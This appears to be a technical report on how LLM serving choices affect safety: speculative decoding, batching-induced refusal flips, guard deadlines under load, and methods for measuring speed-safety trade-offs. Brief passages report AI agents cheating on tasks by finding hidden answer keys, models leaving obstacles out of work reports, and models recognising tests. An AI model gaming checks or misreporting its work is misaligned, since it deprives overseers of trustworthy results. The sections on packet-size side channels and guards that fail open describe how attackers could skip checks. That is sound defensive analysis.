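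All three models became safer and faster. Refusals of harmless but sensitive questions barely rose on Llama 2 7B, from 20.0% to 20.8%. But quality fell, with the 13B model losing almost a fifth of its maths score. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, attack success fell from 49.8% to 5.9% and the maths score from 81.8% to 75.2%.

The speed gain is relative to a service that doesn't use speculative decoding. A relative time per token of 0.71 means about 1.4 times the speed, which is less than exact speculative decoding often achieves, so a provider that already uses the exact rule might lose some speed by switching. The timings come from only 50 prompts, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters.

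### What the rhythm of an answer reveals

Speculative decoding also creates a privacy risk unrelated to refusals. When a service streams an answer, several accepted tokens may travel in one network packet, while a rejected draft leaves a packet with only one token. Encryption hides the words but not packet sizes or timing. These patterns depend on the text, so someone watching the connection may be able to guess what a user is asking about.

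Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) showed this in *When Speculation Spills Secrets* with 50 medical questions whose patterns they had recorded in advance. On a remote vLLM server, a watcher using packet sizes could identify the right question 77.6% of the time when the model's answers varied little and 24% when they varied more, against 2% for guessing. Using timing alone, the watcher could identify it 14.4% of the time at best, and 6.4% when the team simulated a busy server. When the watcher knew only the general kind of question, accuracy with packet sizes was between 20% and 40% on the team's local test systems.

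Providers can hide the pattern, but doing so uses more bandwidth or adds delay. Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes reduced the attack's accuracy to the level of guessing but multiplied the text data sent by 230. If each packet carries two tokens, a 500-token answer comes to about a quarter of a megabyte, which is modest for one user but adds up for a provider that serves millions of answers. Random padding of up to 48 bytes multiplied the data by five to eight. It brought accuracy close to guessing for two of the three techniques in that test, but the watcher still identified about 30% of questions with the third.

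The alternative is to collect the output of several passes and send it together. Grouping 20 passes cut accuracy from 65% to 9% for one technique and from 100% to 52% for another. If the example service produces two tokens per pass at 100 tokens per second, 20 passes take 0.4 seconds, so the first text would appear after about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.4. A service that already releases text one sentence at a time for a guard to check probably hides much of the pattern with no added delay.

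## Batching and heavy load

Exact speculative decoding changed the text of about one answer in eleven in Kadadekar's tests, and he attributed the changes to rounding. Batching, which groups several users' requests on one chip, causes the same kind of rounding difference on any busy service. A user who sends the same prompt at a quiet hour and at a busy one can get different answers, even if the model is set to always pick its most probable token.

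### How other people's requests change a sum

Computers keep a fixed number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to so large a number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) returns 0.1.

The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on the batch size. With a single request, the chip may split each long sum between several cores to keep them busy. With many requests, each core can compute a whole sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and the model's score for beginning with a refusal is the sum of 100 and seven copies of 0.4, which is exactly 102.8. On a busy chip, one core adds the numbers in order, rounding 100.4 back to 100 each time, so the total is 100. On a quiet chip, two cores add four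 numbers each. The first gets 100, the second gets 1.6, and the combined 101.6 rounds to 102. If the score for beginning a harmful answer is 101, the model refuses on the quiet chip and complies on the busy one.

Rounding errors are usually very small, so they matter only when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Identical batches give identical results every time. Thinking Machines Lab traces most of the variation to server load, because users can't know how many other requests will be batched with theirs.

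After one token changes, the rest of the answer can change too. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B about Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers said that he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. Batched and unbatched answers usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, then had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

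A difference at token 103 usually comes too late to change a refusal, because a model's first few words largely determine whether it refuses or complies. Reasoning models may be more exposed, because they write a lot before the visible answer starts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small early differences can change the course of their reasoning.

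### Four paired studies of refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), accepted at an ICML 2026 workshop, brings together four studies of whether batching changes safety behaviour. Each runs the same prompts under two conditions at temperature zero and counts the labels that change. Most of the tests also run ordinary exam questions through the same batches as a capability control. If exam answers change as often as refusals, batching makes answers unstable in general rather than affecting safety in particular.

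Study A tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with batches of 1 to 32 requests. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. Software had labelled refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", so a reviewer read 63 of the apparent flips and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In one of them, Llama 3.2 3B refused to explain how to pick a lock when it ran alone but explained the basic principle in a batch of eight. In most of the others, the model kept the same position in different words and the software recognised only one version.

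Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 138-143*, a longer account of the same research, uses the review to correct the safety rate to 0.6% × 27% ≈ 0.16%, or about one case in 600. Starting from 0.51% would give 0.14%. Both figures are about the same as the capability rate, so most of the apparent safety excess could come from errors by the labelling software. The capability rate may also contain errors, though picking out an A, B, C or D is easier than recognising a refusal.

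The correction is uncertain because it rests on one reviewer and a small sample. With 17 real flips out of 63, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 39%. The Chimeraforge report's example of a false flip is also debatable. In that example, the model's second reply to a question about explosives calls them dangerous and illegal but then continues, "The chemistry involved includes", which reads more like the start of an answer than a refusal.

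Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026) found flips in 1.68% of safety cases and 0.42% of capability cases in a smaller rerun on prompts chosen for being near the boundary. The wording changed in 7% to 11% of all answers. The flip rate didn't rise steadily with batch size. Llama 3.2 1B flipped on one prompt out of 107 (0.9%) at every batch size from 2 to 32, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B went from one flipped prompt at a batch size of 2 to four at 32. For some models, then, halving the batch size would reduce a provider's capacity without improving stability.

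Study B extended the test to 15 models, and the safety excess disappeared. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Safety flip rates ranged from 0.00% to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training didn't predict which models had higher rates. The best predictor was how often a model's wording changed under batching, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a label can't change unless the text does. Wording changes are still a useful screen, because a program can detect them without judging whether either text is a refusal.

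The studies disagree about which way the flips go:

| Test | Flips towards less safe answers | Flips towards safer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Study A, after a fix to the labelling software | 26 | 18 |
| Study A, rerun on borderline prompts | 16 | 6 |
| Study B, 15 models | 81 | 159 |
| Study C, different neighbours in the batch | 28 | 3 |

The same prompt can appear several times in one row, once for each batch size or mix of other prompts in the batch, so the counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The labels in Study B also came from phrase-matching software, the method that produced many false flips in Study A. The direction of the flips probably depends on the model and the prompts.

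In Study C, Kadadekar tested whether the content of neighbouring requests matters. He sent each safety prompt alone and then with seven others, which were harmless questions, jailbreaks, a mixture, or requests that models normally refuse. He found no overall effect, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 4.7 percentage points or more. The flips leaned towards compliance whatever the neighbours contained, which suggests that they came from batching itself rather than from a neighbour's jailbreak. He could confirm that the prompts had shared a batch in only 22.1% of attempts, so the study may have missed a real effect.

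One result from Study C doesn't fit the claim of no effect. With a mixture of neighbours, 12 of 468 prompts flipped on Llama 3.2 3B, 11 of them towards less safe answers. If flips were equally likely in either direction, the chance of a split at least that lopsided would be 26 ÷ 4,096, or 0.006. McNemar's test on those 12 flips is the same calculation, yet the Chimeraforge report gives a McNemar p-value above 0.125 for the refusal rates. The two figures may come from different sets of prompts. Even if the 11-to-1 split is real, the net loss is 10 prompts in 468, or 2.1 percentage points.

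To test the cause in Study D, Kadadekar reran 55 apparent flips from Study A on an H100 data-centre chip, with and without a vLLM setting that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size. The standard mode produced 22 label flips and 25 changes of wording, and the batch-independent mode produced neither. Rounding therefore almost certainly caused the changes for these prompts on that chip.

However, few of those flips were lost refusals. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026) lists 10 from a test of social bias, 8 from a test of truthfulness and 4 from jailbreak prompts. In Study A, responses to three of the four jailbreak prompts had changed from refusal to compliance, but only 15 of the 22 flips on the H100 went in the same direction as before. The addendum counts truthfulness as safety, but the workshop paper's appendix counts it as capability, which would leave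 14 safety flips instead of 22.

The other 33 candidates did not flip on the H100, even in standard mode. Study A used a laptop graphics card, so a different chip or software version could explain the difference. A provider that finds its fragile prompts on one kind of chip can't assume the same prompts will be fragile on another.

All four studies used temperature zero and mostly tested models far smaller than commercial ones. The random sampling that most chat services use introduces much more variation than rounding does.

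### What identical answers cost

The batch-independent mode adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which rules out some of the fastest ways of dividing the work. vLLM's documentation for the mode, *Batch Invariance*, says that it is still in beta and "may impact performance", but gives no figure. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another widely used serving program. Gond and colleagues tested the SGLang mode under rising load, and Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, tested vLLM's mode on a much larger model.

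| Test | Standard mode | Batch-independent mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: 1,000 short answers, Qwen3 8B | 26 s | 42 s | 1.6 |
| Gond and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B, 12 requests/s, median total time | 2.15 s | 4.64 s | 2.2 |
| Same, p99 | 13.2 s | 28 s | 2.1 |
| Gond and colleagues: 18 requests/s, median total time | 2.84 s | 10.6 s | 3.7 |
| Same, p99 | 17.4 s | 71.1 s | 4.1 |
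| Zhao and colleagues: Qwen3-235B, time for one token with 32 users | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms | 4.6 |

The slowdown grows with load, as a textbook queueing model would predict. If every request takes 34% more work, a service at 70% load rises to 94%, and the average wait goes from about 2 service times to about 16. On Qwen3-235B, each user's text slows from about 52 tokens per second to 11. That is slower than the 12.5 tokens per second that MLCommons requires in its server test of GPT-OSS 120B, a different model.

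The mode also slows users who don't need it, because all requests in a batch are processed with the same arithmetic. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which required a reproducible answer, total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

Two newer methods recover much of the speed. One, Gond and colleagues' system, generates text at full speed, then recomputes a fixed-size block of recent tokens and returns to the last matching token if any differ. The service runs this check only when a user requests reproducible output. With 2% of traffic using the check, the median total time at 12 requests per second was 2.21 seconds, compared with 2.15 in standard mode. Users who request reproducible output receive their text in blocks because the service releases tokens only after checking them.

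Zhao and colleagues pad every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests, so the order of the sums never changes, and they process each prompt alone. This cut the time per token from 88.4 to 32.6 milliseconds. But the padding is wasteful when a service has few requests, and the method is intended for large offline jobs.

The mode makes responses predictable, but not necessarily safer. The lock-picking prompt would get the same answer every time, but that answer might be the compliant one. Because flips run in both directions, none of this evidence shows that the mode lowers the attack success rate, so it adds delay without a known gain in safety. It does help with testing, since a provider that has seen a model refuse a dangerous prompt can expect the same refusal on the same chip and software. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals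 alongside capability questions, at the batch size and on the software that the service uses. This testing adds no delay for users.

### When the guard runs out of time

Heavy load can also weaken the protection around the model, for example by making a guard miss its deadline. In Chimeraforge's tests, small models scored the same on safety whether they received one request at a time or eight at once, but the tests did not include a guard with a deadline.

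If a guard doesn't respond in time, it "fails open" when the service lets the text through, as happens with Azure's filter, and "fails closed" when the service blocks the text.

The textbook queue gives a rough idea of how quickly this could become a problem. If a guard takes s seconds on average, the service allows it d seconds, and the guard's load is ρ, then the share of checks that miss the deadline is

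e^(−(1 − ρ) × d ÷ s)

Suppose the guard takes 36 milliseconds, like SentGuard, and has 0.4 seconds to run before the example service's first token. Suppose also that running it lowers the attack success rate from 20% to 8%.

| Load on the guard | Checks that miss the deadline | Attack success rate if the service fails open |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| 70% | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| 80% | 11% | 9.3% |
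| 90% | 33% | 12% |
| 95% | 57% | 15% |

At 90% load, the average rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent one-in-three chance of skipping the guard, someone who sends the same prompt five times has an 87% chance of skipping it at least once. The attacker then doesn't need a prompt that fools the guard, although the model may still refuse.

A service that fails closed, rejecting any request not checked by the deadline, would keep the attack success rate at 8% or lower but turn away a third of its harmless requests. If the provider instead removed the deadline and made every request wait for its check, the guard's p99 latency would be about 1.7 seconds at 90% load, compared with 0.3 seconds at 50%. These figures assume a single machine and highly variable checking times. A provider with many guard machines would miss fewer deadlines at the same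 load, but misses would still rise steeply near full capacity.

Speed and safety do conflict here, but spare capacity resolves the conflict. Doubling the number of guard machines would cut the load from 90% to 45% and nearly eliminate missed deadlines. Small guards need few chips, so this may be one of the cheaper fixes for a provider.

A service can also save time by having the model reason less, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. In Fu and colleagues' tests, lower reasoning effort made GPT-OSS-20B much less safe on disguised requests. If a provider lowered effort only at busy times, a refusal test run at a quiet time would miss any resulting loss of safety. Testers would need to record the effort setting with each answer.

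## What comparisons between fast and slow models can show

Few customers can test a commercial model at different loads and effort settings, but anyone can compare published scores. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. The table lists five of these rates beside generation speeds from Artificial Analysis. Speeds are available for only four of the five models, and three of those speeds are for earlier versions.

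| Model | Runs with cheating | Generation speed | Version behind the speed figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 54 tokens/s | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 103 tokens/s | Same version, maximum effort |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 212 tokens/s | Grok 4.3, June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 222 tokens/s | Gemini 3.5 Flash, June 2026 |

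The June speeds come from MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis data. Among the four models with a speed, the faster ones always cheat more. If speed and cheating were unrelated, four models would show this pattern one time in 24. Even so, the table gives almost no evidence that speed makes models less safe.

### Fast by which measure?

A model's speed can change a lot between versions. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 69 tokens per second at maximum effort, which makes Fable 5.2 about 49% faster by its measurements. Anthropic claims a gain of up to 30%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Differences in load or hardware when the speeds were measured could explain the discrepancy between the two figures. The speeds for the older Grok and Gemini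 models are therefore at best a rough guide to the speeds of the versions that Gray Swan tested.

The ranking also depends on how speed is measured. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Fable 5.2 generates text almost twice as fast as GPT-6 Astra did, but users wait 231.55 seconds for the first token of its answer. It also averages 44.1 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, against a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models, which places it 72nd out of 73. Someone looking for a trade-off could therefore find one by choosing the measure that shows it.

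Most of that wait is probably reasoning, since at low effort Fable 5.1 began its answers after 2.27 seconds. A cheating rate must therefore be paired with a speed measured at the same effort setting, and many comparisons mix settings. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra at its "xhigh" setting with Fable 5.2 at maximum effort on a test of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

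That comparison was also flawed because Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113. The leaderboard dropped the nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. Anthropic's guards trigger the fallback, so the missing tasks are not a random sample. The fallback affects speed figures too. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1, older Claude models wrote about 4% of the output.

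### Why five models are too few

Four companies made the five models in the table, and only Google made two of them. If a statistical analysis gives each company its own baseline rate, its estimate of the effect of speed depends entirely on the difference between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those two models also belong to different generations, so the analysis could not separate the effect of speed from the effect of a newer training run.

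The rest of Gray Swan's ranking suggests that the developer matters a lot. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI promotes GPT-6.2 Sol partly for its speed, and it costs a quarter as much per token as Astra. It cheated in 1.1% of runs, compared with 0.8% for Astra. If Gray Swan ran each scenario 20 times, the difference would be about one or two runs out of 500. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Neon but far less often than the older Flash model.

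Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, traces cheating to training. When the reward depends only on whether a check is satisfied, a model may pick up ways to satisfy it that skip the actual work. This explanation does not involve serving speed, and running the same model on faster chips would not change its training.

Models also rank differently on aspects of safety other than cheating. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, failing in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases within 15 attacks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes a second cheating test, CheatBench from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating probability on that test, 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Any OpenAI model in that ranking therefore scored 39% or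 worse, although OpenAI holds the top four places in Gray Swan's ranking. The two tests may have covered different model versions.

GPT-6.2 Astra had a low cheating rate, but some of its other results were less favourable. OpenAI's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both GPT-6.2 models left known obstacles out of their work reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI also changed the models' refusal boundaries after noticing that the models had become easier to jailbreak. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which could make its test scores look better than its behaviour in ordinary use.

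### What affects both speed and safety

Model size is the most obvious confounder, a factor that affects both speed and safety and so can create or hide a link between them. Smaller models are usually faster and easier to fool.

Adjusting for size is hard because companies rarely publish the size of their closed models. Artificial Analysis sorts open models by their number of parameters and closed ones by price. Its top price class includes every closed model above $1 per million tokens, in a weighted average of three input tokens to one output token. GPT-6.2 Astra averages $16 and GPT-6.2 Sol $4 at the prices in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so both fall in this class. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to size. OpenAI and Anthropic each cut the prices of their top models by 20% in November.

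Hardware directly affects only speed, but it confounds comparisons between models when companies run particular kinds of model on fast chips. MEO Advisors lists OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B at 358 tokens per second and the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B at 268, presumably because faster hosts serve the larger one. The fastest specialised chips mostly run open models, and Gray Swan found open models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. A chart of open and closed models together would show that the fastest services are less safe, even if the chips had no effect on safety.

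Training budget and developer can also confound the comparison. A rich company can afford more safety training, more chips and better serving software, which would tend to make its models both safer and faster. This can hide a real trade-off. Heavy load slows a service and can make guards miss their deadlines, so a comparison made at a busy hour may confuse the effects of load with those of the model.

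Reasoning effort is harder to handle because the right treatment depends on why the provider chose the setting, which a public table doesn't show. If two models have different default settings for reasons unrelated to speed, effort is a confounder, and a fair comparison sets it to the same level in both. But if a provider lowers effort to answer faster, and the model then misses more disguised requests, the faster service is less safe because of the lower effort. Adjusting for effort in that case would remove the trade-off the study was looking for.

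Which models get released can also create a link between speed and poor safety. A slow model with weak safety training has little to offer customers, so a company may never release it. If the models on the market are fast and unsafe, fast and safe, or slow and safe, the fast ones will be less safe on average, even though no company had to give up safety to gain speed.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester measures 20 models, ten fast and ten slow. These numbers are invented.

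| Size class | Fast models | Attack success rate | Slow models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | 19% | 2 | 21% |
| Large | 2 | 4% | 8 | 6% |
| All | 10 | 16% | 10 | 9% |

The overall rate for the fast models is (8 × 19 + 2 × 4) ÷ 10 = 16%, and for the slow ones it is (2 × 21 + 8 × 6) ÷ 10 = 9%. The fast models look much less safe overall, but within each size class their rate is two points lower. This happens because eight of the ten fast models are small, compared with two of the ten slow ones, and small models in this example are easier to attack. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

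To remove the effect of size, the tester can calculate what each group's rate would be if half its models were small and half were large. That gives (19 + 4) ÷ 2 = 11.5% for the fast models and (21 + 6) ÷ 2 = 13.5% for the slow ones. The method works here because size is the only confounder and the tester knows each model's size. With real models, developer, generation and training would still differ among models of the same size. Grouping the 20 models by all these factors would leave most groups with one model or none.

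### Refusing and cheating both save time

Sometimes the direction of cause is the reverse of what it appears to be. Refusals are short, so a model that refuses more finishes sooner on average. If it refuses a share r of the test prompts, the example service's times of 0.7 seconds for a 30-token refusal and 5.4 for a 500-token answer give

average total time = r × 0.7 + (1 − r) × 5.4

A model that refuses 5% of prompts averages about 5.2 seconds per response, and one that refuses 25% averages about 4.2. The second looks 18% faster because refusals finish sooner, even though both models run on identical hardware and write at the same speed. Comparing total times therefore makes cautious models look fast, which could hide a real trade-off. Caution can also make a model look slower. When a guard flags a request to Fable, another model has to start a new answer, so a more sensitive guard increases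 the average response time.

Dividing the number of tokens by the total time does not solve the problem, because the wait for the first token takes up more of a short reply. The refusal would score 30 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 43 tokens per second and the full answer 500 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 93. Artificial Analysis avoids this by measuring speed only after the first piece of text arrives. Testers could also ask every model for harmless text of the same length. Or they could compare only the prompts that both models answered, but that drops the sensitive prompts, which are the most likely to trigger a slow guard.

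Cheating also saves time, because an agent that finds a hidden answer key skips most of the work. A model that cheats often may therefore look fast on time per task. A tester could check this by timing only the runs in which the agent did the work, but the models that cheat most would then have the fewest runs left, probably on the easiest tasks.

Speed can also distort safety measurements. The UK AISI counts cheating by having a language model read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions. The institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. A model that saves time by writing less reasoning gives the monitor less evidence, so it could appear more honest than a slower model that cheats equally often.

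### One open model on several hosts

A tester can remove most of these confounders by comparing the same open model on different hosts, since many companies host the same model at widely different speeds. Cerebras's chips run GPT-OSS 120B almost five times as fast as the median measured in June. The model's size, developer, generation and training are the same on every host, so a difference in refusals must come from how the host runs the model or what the host adds to it.

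This comparison assumes that each host really runs the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a way to check this in *Model Equality Testing*. An auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from the host and from a reference copy of the model. If the two are the same, a host answer should resemble a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other. The test measures

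difference = (similarity among host answers) + (similarity among reference answers) − 2 × (similarity between host and reference answers)

A simple measure of similarity is the share of positions at which two answers match. To compare a host with the reference model, an auditor adds the average similarity among the host's answers to the average similarity among the reference answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between host and reference answers. If all three similarities are 0.6, the difference is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If host and reference answers match at only half of positions, and the other two similarities are still 0.6, the difference is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. The auditor then has to check whether a difference that large could arise by chance. In a test of 31 commercial offerings of four Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published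 weights.

Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, later published a narrower test, a vendor verifier. It sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to outside hosts of its Kimi K2 model, then compares how accurately each calls other software. Both audits can find a host that runs a model badly, but neither measures whether the host's model refuses fewer harmful requests. To measure that, an auditor would need to send every host harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful.

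A link between faster hosts and fewer refusals of harmful requests would be hard to interpret. One host may be fast because it compresses the cache, which can remove refusals, and another because it bought better chips, which should not affect them. The average over all hosts would depend on how many use each method. A host may also add its own guard or system prompt, or change its settings at busy times. To judge a particular speed technique, an auditor needs to know which hosts use it, and many hosts do not publish that.

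### Standard and fast modes of one service

Some providers sell the same model at two speeds. Anthropic offers a fast mode for *Claude Fable 5.2* that generates text up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price, and OpenAI sells similar modes. Comparing the two modes avoids differences between hosts, as long as the tester uses the same effort setting and sends each prompt to both modes at about the same time.

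A model that samples its words at random can answer the same prompt differently even in the same mode, so the tester should first run the standard mode twice. If 3% of prompts switch between refusal and compliance across the two standard runs, and 3% switch between standard and fast, the fast mode has added no instability. The tester should also report the net shift towards compliance, as Kaya did for compressed models.

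The comparison assumes that both modes use the same weights and the same guards. A provider could make a fast mode by giving each user a larger share of a chip, which should leave the model's refusals almost unchanged. It could also use a compressed copy of the model or a looser rule for accepting drafted tokens, and either might weaken refusals. If they did, the test would show that this fast product is less safe, but not that every fast product must be less safe.

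A test that records only refusals can also miss the extra text that users see in a faster mode before a guard running in the background stops the answer. If the tester counted an attack as stopped whenever the guard cut the answer off, the attack success rate would be the same in the fast and slow modes.

Data from real customers is a poor substitute for sending the same prompts to both modes. The customers who pay double for speed probably include a larger share of programmers and businesses, and may make fewer harmful requests. A lower rate of flagged requests in the fast mode could therefore be due entirely to who uses it.

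A developer's published safety scores apply to the fast mode only if the developer tested that mode or changed nothing that affects the answers. A system card should therefore state which serving configuration it covers.

### Sudden changes in load or hardware

A natural experiment uses an outside event that changes one factor for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Chen and colleagues used server congestion this way to study how waiting affects users. A researcher could test safety the same way by sending a fixed set of prompts to a service every day and comparing the results from before and after a sudden change in speed.

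Anthropic created an opportunity of this kind when it lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code on March 4, 2026. A researcher who had been sending the same disguised harmful requests since February could have checked whether their success rate jumped on that date. A jump would be evidence that the lower effort had caused it, provided that nothing else in the service changed at the same time.

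That condition often fails, because providers regularly update models, guards and system prompts. A researcher can partly correct for this by also tracking a similar service that did not get faster. In an invented example, a provider moves one service to faster chips, and the success rate of a fixed set of attacks rises from 8% to 12%. On a second service, which stayed on the old chips, it rises from 9% to 12% over the same period. Then

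estimated effect = (12 − 8) − (12 − 9) = 1 percentage point

The other three points probably come from something that affected both services, such as a looser guard. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that the two services would have changed by the same amount without the new chips. It fails if the provider updated the guard on only the faster service at the same time, which is plausible because a faster model gives the old guard less time.

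Comparing busy and quiet periods has a different weakness. A service may be slow in the evening because more people are using it, and evening users may ask different things from daytime users. Using the same prompts in both periods removes that difference, but a provider may respond to heavy load by lowering effort, sending requests to a smaller model or letting text through when a guard is late. The researcher would see only the combined effect of these responses, which shows whether the service is less safe when it is busy, but not which response is responsible or whether spare capacity would prevent it. A provider can separate the effects by changing one setting at a time and randomly assigning requests to the old and new settings.

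## An experiment that could measure the trade-off

Changing one setting at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, a guard may add no delay on a quiet service but several seconds on a busy one, so timing it only at a quiet hour would miss the delay. A factorial experiment avoids this problem by running every combination of the settings under study. A provider could run the experiment described here on its own machines, and a university group could run it with an open model and rented chips.

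### The plan

The tester keeps the model's weights, system prompt and reasoning effort fixed, along with the guard and its threshold, and varies four settings:

- the key-value cache, at 16 bits or 8 bits
- speculative decoding, off or on with the exact acceptance rule
- the guard, which is absent, checks in the background, or blocks each sentence until it passes
- the load, at three arrival rates

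This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. Every combination gets the same number of chips. With no guard, all the chips serve the main model, so the comparison includes the computing power the guard uses as well as the delay it adds. Each run helps estimate the effects of all four factors. If the tester runs each combination three times, 36 of the 108 runs use each guard setting.

The tester can't switch settings between requests, because a new cache format requires a server restart, and background and blocking checks would slow each other down if they shared a queue. Each combination therefore runs as a separate block of requests, and the tester randomizes the order of the 36 blocks for each of the three passes. In a fixed order, a fault that slowed the machines on the last day would look like an effect of the combinations that ran last. *Load Testing for Machine Learning Model Serving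 Systems at Scale* (2026) describes further controls: fix the software versions, compare runs from the same hours of the day, and discard the warm-up period.

Repeating the same prompts in every block creates another problem, because many services store the intermediate results of recent prompts and reuse them when the same prompt arrives again. Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026) warn in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* that time to first token then depends on the order of the requests. The tester has to empty this store between blocks, or repeated prompts will look faster.

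A block might contain 80,000 requests: 4,000 attacks, 4,000 harmless prompts that sound alarming, 2,000 exam questions and 70,000 ordinary chats. Attacks make up 5% of this traffic. If they made up half, a two-stage guard would send far more requests to its slow stage than it would on a real service, which would distort the measured delays. At 8 to 15 requests per second, a block takes between 1.5 and 2.8 hours, and three passes through all 36 combinations take about nine days.

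The scoring borrows from *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), in which a team from Microsoft and the research company Goodfire scored what finally reached the user rather than only the filter's accuracy. Most of the other methods come from studies covered in earlier sections, and the design has to fix a weakness in each.

| Earlier work | Method to keep | Weakness | Repair |
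|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar, speculative decoding | Same prompts under every setting, with a 3-point equivalence margin | Reliable only for differences of 7.4 to 8.3 points; no random sampling | More prompts, with answers sampled at the service's normal temperature |
| Kadadekar, batching | Exam questions as controls, human review of flips | Confirmed that prompts shared a batch in only 22.1% of attempts | Log which requests ran together |
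| Xu and colleagues | Refusal loss, counted prompt by prompt | Counted flips in one direction | Count both directions |
| Yu and colleagues | Checks that overlap with writing | Simulated delays with no queue | Time real requests under load |
| Kavumba and colleagues | Guard's time per decision, divided by the model's time per token | One chip for each guard | Share the guard among many conversations |
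| Cunningham and colleagues | Scoring live traffic without blocking it | No delay figures | Time every verdict |
| Hu and colleagues | Scoring what reaches the user | Timed only parts of the process | Time the whole request |

### Why requests should arrive at a fixed rate

*Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2006) distinguishes closed tests, in which each simulated user waits for a reply before sending the next request, from open tests, in which requests arrive whether or not earlier ones have been answered.

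Suppose a tester plans to send a guard one check every 100 milliseconds for 100 seconds, and a check normally takes 36 milliseconds. Midway through, the guard freezes for 5 seconds and then clears its backlog in one batch. A client that waits for each reply before sending the next check has only one check in progress during the freeze. It records one slow check out of about 950, so p99 is still 36 milliseconds. If the client instead keeps sending on schedule, 50 checks arrive during the freeze and wait between 0.1 and 5 seconds. They are 5% of the 1,000 checks, so p99 is about 4 seconds.

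Engineers call this error coordinated omission. Brooker (2023), in *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse*, simulated a server that was busy 80% of the time and had an occasional slow request. A single client that waited for each response before sending its next request measured a p99 below 1 millisecond. When requests arrived independently, the p99 was over 25 milliseconds.

*LLMRunner* (2026) argues for simulated users who pause to read each reply before sending the next message, because people in a chat behave that way. But new people keep arriving at a public service even when it slows down. The tester can reproduce both behaviors by starting new conversations at a fixed rate and having each one wait for its replies. The tester should time each conversation's opening request from its scheduled send time, even if the testing program sends it late.

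The plan must also specify what clients do when a request times out. When Brooker's simulated clients retried any request that took longer than 15 milliseconds, the extra traffic slowed the server further and caused more timeouts, and the queue grew without limit.

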